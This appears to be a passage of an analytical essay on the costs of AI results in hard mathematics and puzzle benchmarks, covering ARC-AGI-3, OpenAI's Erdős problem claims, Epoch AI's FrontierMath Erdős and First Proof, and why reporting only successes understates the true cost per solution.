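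Unlike o3, Astra also scored higher when it cost less. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5% for $38,000 at the low reasoning setting and 62.7% for $26,000 at the maximum. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that a model that thinks too little makes more useless moves, and processing each move adds to the cost. Because spending more didn't consistently raise the score, a slope like the one for o3 would be meaningless here.

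A cheaper system is already part of the way there. Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-3 scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. Even at $10 an hour, renting the card would cost $90. The comparison with $19,000 is loose, because the games aren't the same ones that Astra played and the $90 leaves out the cost of training, but the difference is still very large for a gap of three months. No offline system has come close to 99.9%, and the competition's $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

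### What ARC Prize concluded

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and a noticeable step up in what leading models can do, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), from a Brazilian technology site, reported the perfect score alongside users' accounts of the model's failures.

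When ARC Prize announced the o3 result, it said AGI would be here when people could no longer create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. Each version of the benchmark so far has been an attempt to find such tasks. AI systems took about five years to score around 85% on the first version and less than a year on the second, where *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6%. On the third, they took about six months to reach 99.9%. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can invent new ideas. Most people don't find inventing new ideas easy either, which suggests that it is getting harder to find simple tasks that defeat the best models.

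## Trials on hard mathematics and real work that count failures and costs

ARC Prize chooses its puzzles before it tests a model and counts every puzzle the model fails. For most of AI's famous results in mathematics, someone instead tried a model on unsolved problems and announced the ones it solved. Suppose a company spends $200 on each of 1,000 unsolved problems and the model solves ten. The company has spent $200,000, or $20,000 per solution, but anyone who hears only about the successes will think a solution costs $200.

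Terence Tao discussed this kind of evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list four shortcomings that he identified:

- People announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used.
- It is unclear how much help the model got from mathematicians.
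- Some or all of a solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data.

Fifth, Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether last year's model could have produced a result announced today.

### OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* on 1 August 2026. The solutions came from an internal version of the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. One of them settled a question from 1999 about groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetries. Every group that anyone had examined was "sofic", which roughly means that shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it, but Astra constructed one that isn't. Astra also wrote a Lean proof of each result.

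Using the prices of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI put the cost of the "total number of tokens" behind the solutions at about $2,000. This most naturally means $2,000 for all ten problems, or about $200 each. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) gives the same interpretation, but Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, thought OpenAI had spent up to $2,000 on each problem. GPT-6 Astra's own prices turned out to be about twice Sol's, so the total at those prices would be nearer $4,000.

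The figure doesn't include the problems that Astra failed to solve. It covers the tokens needed to find solutions to "these problems", and OpenAI called the ten a selection. It is also unclear whether the figure includes failed attempts at those ten. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent a lot on each one. Brown didn't say how many. If OpenAI tried 20 problems, the true cost per solution was perhaps $400, and if it tried 1,000, the cost was closer to $20,000.

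OpenAI also didn't publish a comparison with older models, but Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, provided one. Within 24 hours, he had solutions to five of the ten problems from Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. So at least half of the results didn't depend on an ability that only Astra had. But Alpöge had the advantage of knowing that all ten problems were within reach of an AI model. If only one open problem in 20 is within reach, someone without that knowledge has to pay for 19 failures for each success.

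Some of the ideas were not new either. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller recognised the main argument in one proof from a paper he had co-written in 2016. The non-sofic group result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI first said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but later changed the wording. The complaint was mostly about missing credit, and the results still count as research because mathematicians also build on each other's papers. But if a model does best where most of the pieces of a proof already exist, its successes are a poor guide to how it would do on other problems.

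In October 2025, an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, then deleted the post when it emerged that the model had found complete solutions already in the literature.

### Trials that report a success rate

Those ten problems came from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains the catalogue as a website, and AI companies and amateurs have used it as an informal test. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two trials for which Google DeepMind disclosed how many problems it covered. In January 2026, researchers reported using Gemini to go through 700 problems listed as open. They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

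In May, a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost of each problem attempted, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or nearly $12,000 at $300 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine solutions belong to only seven of Bloom's numbered problems, and that the agent unambiguously settled only four of those.

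These success rates are also hard to interpret because Erdős problems vary so much in difficulty. Bloom says that many of the ones AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. A model could solve a hundred problems like these and still be unable to solve one that specialists have worked on for decades.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom and the research group Epoch AI therefore built a benchmark from the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose 68 conjectures whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

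Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks that the proof is valid and that the model hasn't altered the statement. The model has no human help or internet access, but it can write and run programs and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

This design deals with most of the shortcomings on Tao's list. Epoch AI chose the problems before the test and reports all the failures. No complete solution existed for a model to memorise. Lean checks the proofs, so a wrong one can't pass by luck.

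Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. With a $300 limit on every attempt, the whole run comes to about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that this is a modest price for an important result. It can't be compared with the cost of human work, because nobody knows what it would cost to hire people to solve problems that have resisted mathematicians for decades.

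A pricing mistake gives some idea of what a bigger budget would have achieved. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used Sol's, and the failed attempts ran until they had actually cost $545 to $572, nearly double the budget. During the extra time, Astra solved one more conjecture, at a cost of $405. That raised the number of solutions from two to three, but Epoch AI left the third out of the score.

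Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets or changes to the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 | |

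(Astra also failed on the remaining seven conjectures, which had fewer completed attempts.)

No. 1, for example, is about sets of numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra disproved the conjecture.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The total is roughly 11 times the cost of the benchmark run, for two and a half times as many solutions. The share solved rose from 2.9% to 7.4%, a little over four percentage points per tenfold increase in spending. That rate is close to the o3 preview's on ARC-AGI-1, but it is only a rough guide because Epoch AI changed so much between attempts.

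Reporting only the successes in the same data would be misleading. The cheapest successful attempts at the five conjectures cost $47, $154, $363, $405 and $617. If Epoch AI had counted only those attempts, the total would have been $1,586, but the actual cost was about 140 times higher. The ratio for OpenAI is unknown and could be much smaller or much larger, since it depends on which problems the company tried and how soon it gave up.

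### What the failures show about repeated attempts

Astra solved the first two conjectures in the table in all ten attempts, so these successes were clearly not lucky guesses. It also didn't just repeat one memorised argument, since on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six solutions to No. 74 and three among the four solutions to No. 126. Paying for many attempts at these conjectures was unnecessary.

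All 172 attempts at the 56 unsolved conjectures failed. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance of them all failing would be only 3%, so the average success rate was probably below 2%. The model could still be capable of solving a few of these conjectures, because a model that succeeds a third of the time will fail three times in a row in 30% of cases. But at a true success rate of 1%, a solution would take 100 attempts on average, or about $55,000 at the price of Astra's failed attempts. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a given conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved or no chance at all.

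Extra attempts helped only on the three conjectures that Astra solved some of the time, so spending much more added few solutions.

The scores may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because it has to translate its arguments into Lean within the budget. In May 2026, another OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. Some of the 172 failures could have contained a correct idea that Astra couldn't formalise within the budget.

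By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 unsolved conjectures between them, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which used a newer internal model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the release contained 372 results, almost all from one agent given one prompt.

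Bloom had fixed the list in August, so 17 of 68 is a success rate for the whole list rather than a selection of successes. A quarter of these problems were solved within about two months, compared with the 7% that Astra solved in Epoch AI's attempts. That suggests better models achieved far more than repeated attempts with Astra did. However, the count doesn't show how much outsiders spent, and they weren't limited to $300 per problem or to a single attempt. Even a single prompt can start a very long and expensive run.

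Future scores will need an adjustment because the published proofs may enter the training data of later models. Among the models Epoch AI had tested by the end of October, the latest training cutoff was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 conjectures. For newer models, Epoch AI can leave out the conjectures solved before those models' training cutoffs and compare all models on the rest.

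### Whether later models need fewer attempts

Open problems are a harsh test, and the evidence that an expensive result soon becomes cheap is better for research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on batches of ten such problems and publishes the costs. In its third batch, in October 2026, it tested GPT-6 Astra alone and ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that uses Astra with far more computation.

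| System | Previous batch | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 for $117 | 7 of 10 for $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 for $3,200 | 9 of 10 for $1,888 |

In October, the model alone solved as many problems as ProofCouncil had in the previous batch, for about a ninetieth of the cost. This ratio is very approximate because the batches had different problems and only ten each. But the pattern is the same as on ARC-AGI, and here the problems were new each time, so developers couldn't have trained on earlier versions.

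Spending more still helped, as ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone at about 52 times the cost. But higher spending didn't make up for a weak model. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 also cost about $2,000, and every answer it submitted had major errors.

Epoch AI made a more explicit prediction about repeated attempts in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), published that October. FrontierMath's main set had 290 private problems, in three levels of difficulty called Tiers 1–3. The answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, so a model can't get them by guessing. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times:

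| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added less to the score than the last, so returns were worse than log-linear. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would probably never score above 50%, however many attempts it had.

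Different models solve slightly different problems, so Epoch AI also combined every run of every model it had on record. Together, these runs had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI estimated that more runs of GPT-5 might add 1 point, more runs of ChatGPT Agent 6 points, and more runs of all the other models perhaps another 6, for a ceiling of 70%. If up to 10% of the problems were faulty, that left about 20% that the models of the time could not solve even with more runs.

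Epoch AI expected later models to reliably solve the problems that earlier ones had solved only occasionally, and this largely happened. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the main set in one run, more than GPT-5 had solved across 32 runs.

The clearest evidence comes from Tier 4, a separate set of 48 even harder problems. In *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI reports that all earlier models together had solved 13 of them. In one run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 (85%) and four of the 35 that no model had solved before (11%). A rare success was therefore a good sign that the next model would solve the problem. The test doesn't show whether it would do so cheaply, because the Pro models are OpenAI's more expensive versions and Epoch AI didn't publish the cost of the run.

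OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, so it may have trained on them. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved only five of those 28, compared with ten of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen.

### Whether models broke through the ceiling

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4. These scores are above the 70% ceiling estimated eight months earlier, but the comparison may be misleading because Epoch AI had just corrected the benchmark after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Its 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in 10%.

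This makes the old ceiling hard to interpret. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit, no matter how many times it tries. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems in the main set and five that it removed. Fable 5's score corresponds to about 248 of the 285 private problems in the new version. Up to 123 of these could be corrected problems, which leaves as few as 125 that Epoch AI hadn't changed. Since earlier models had already solved 165 problems in the old version, the corrections could in principle account for the entire improvement.

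Corrections to the problems can't explain all of the gain on Tier 4. Fable 5 solved about 36 of the 41 private problems in the new version, and Epoch AI had corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so Fable 5 solved at least 24 unchanged ones. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, all models together had solved only 20. At least four of the unchanged problems, and probably more, have therefore been solved for the first time since then.

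Later models solved problems that no earlier model had solved in any recorded run, but nobody can say how many of those problems were beyond the ceiling Epoch AI had in mind. A flat curve can mean that the remaining problems are too hard for the model or that the answer key is wrong. Running the model more times, as Epoch AI did with 100 extra attempts at each of ten problems, can't distinguish between these explanations.

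### Work without a cheap check

FrontierMath and Lean make checking almost effortless once someone has written the answer key or the formal statement. Checking ordinary mathematical writing takes much more work, as First Proof shows. GPT-6 Astra produced its ten solutions for $36, but First Proof brought together 30 expert reviewers for two days to grade the five systems. That is more than a day of expert time per solution, since there were at most 50, although several reviewers may have read the same one.

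The reviewers also found that correct proofs could still make poor papers. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Even ProofCouncil received negative average scores on a third of its answers.

With most professional work, unlike a proof in Lean, somebody has to read the result carefully to find out whether it is good. That limits how much repeated attempts can save.

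Suppose that each attempt at a task has a probability p of being good enough, and that checking an attempt costs a fraction h of what a person would charge to do the whole task. Finding a good attempt takes 1/p checks on average, so the checking alone costs h/p times the person's fee. Even if the computation is free, repeated attempts save money only if

p > h

Checking a proof with a proof checker takes almost no human time, so it can be worth paying for attempts that succeed one time in 1,000. When a report takes an eight-hour day to write and an hour to check, a model that produces a good report one time in ten requires about ten hours of checking for each good report. It is then more expensive than a person, even if the tokens are free. Repeated attempts therefore help most where checking takes little human time, and a model must be fairly reliable before they help at all on work where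 a person has to judge every result.

Using a model for the checking would make h much smaller, but only works if the model's judgement is good. Quanta Magazine reports that Liam Price, an amateur who has solved Erdős problems with chatbots, gives each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until he has one that looks workable. Mathematicians still have to check the result, because Price doesn't know enough mathematics to do it himself. Bloom told the magazine that other people post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI wrote and checked but no person has read.

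Repeated attempts may also fail for the same reason. The formula for repeated sampling assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. But Epoch AI reports that the person who wrote a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved thinks models get it wrong because they rely on a plausible assumption and don't try to prove it. If a model makes the same false assumption every time, all of its attempts will fail, however many it makes.

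Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right, but someone who cannot check the answers needs the model to be right every time. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts is right is 99.97%, but the chance that all five are right is only 33%.
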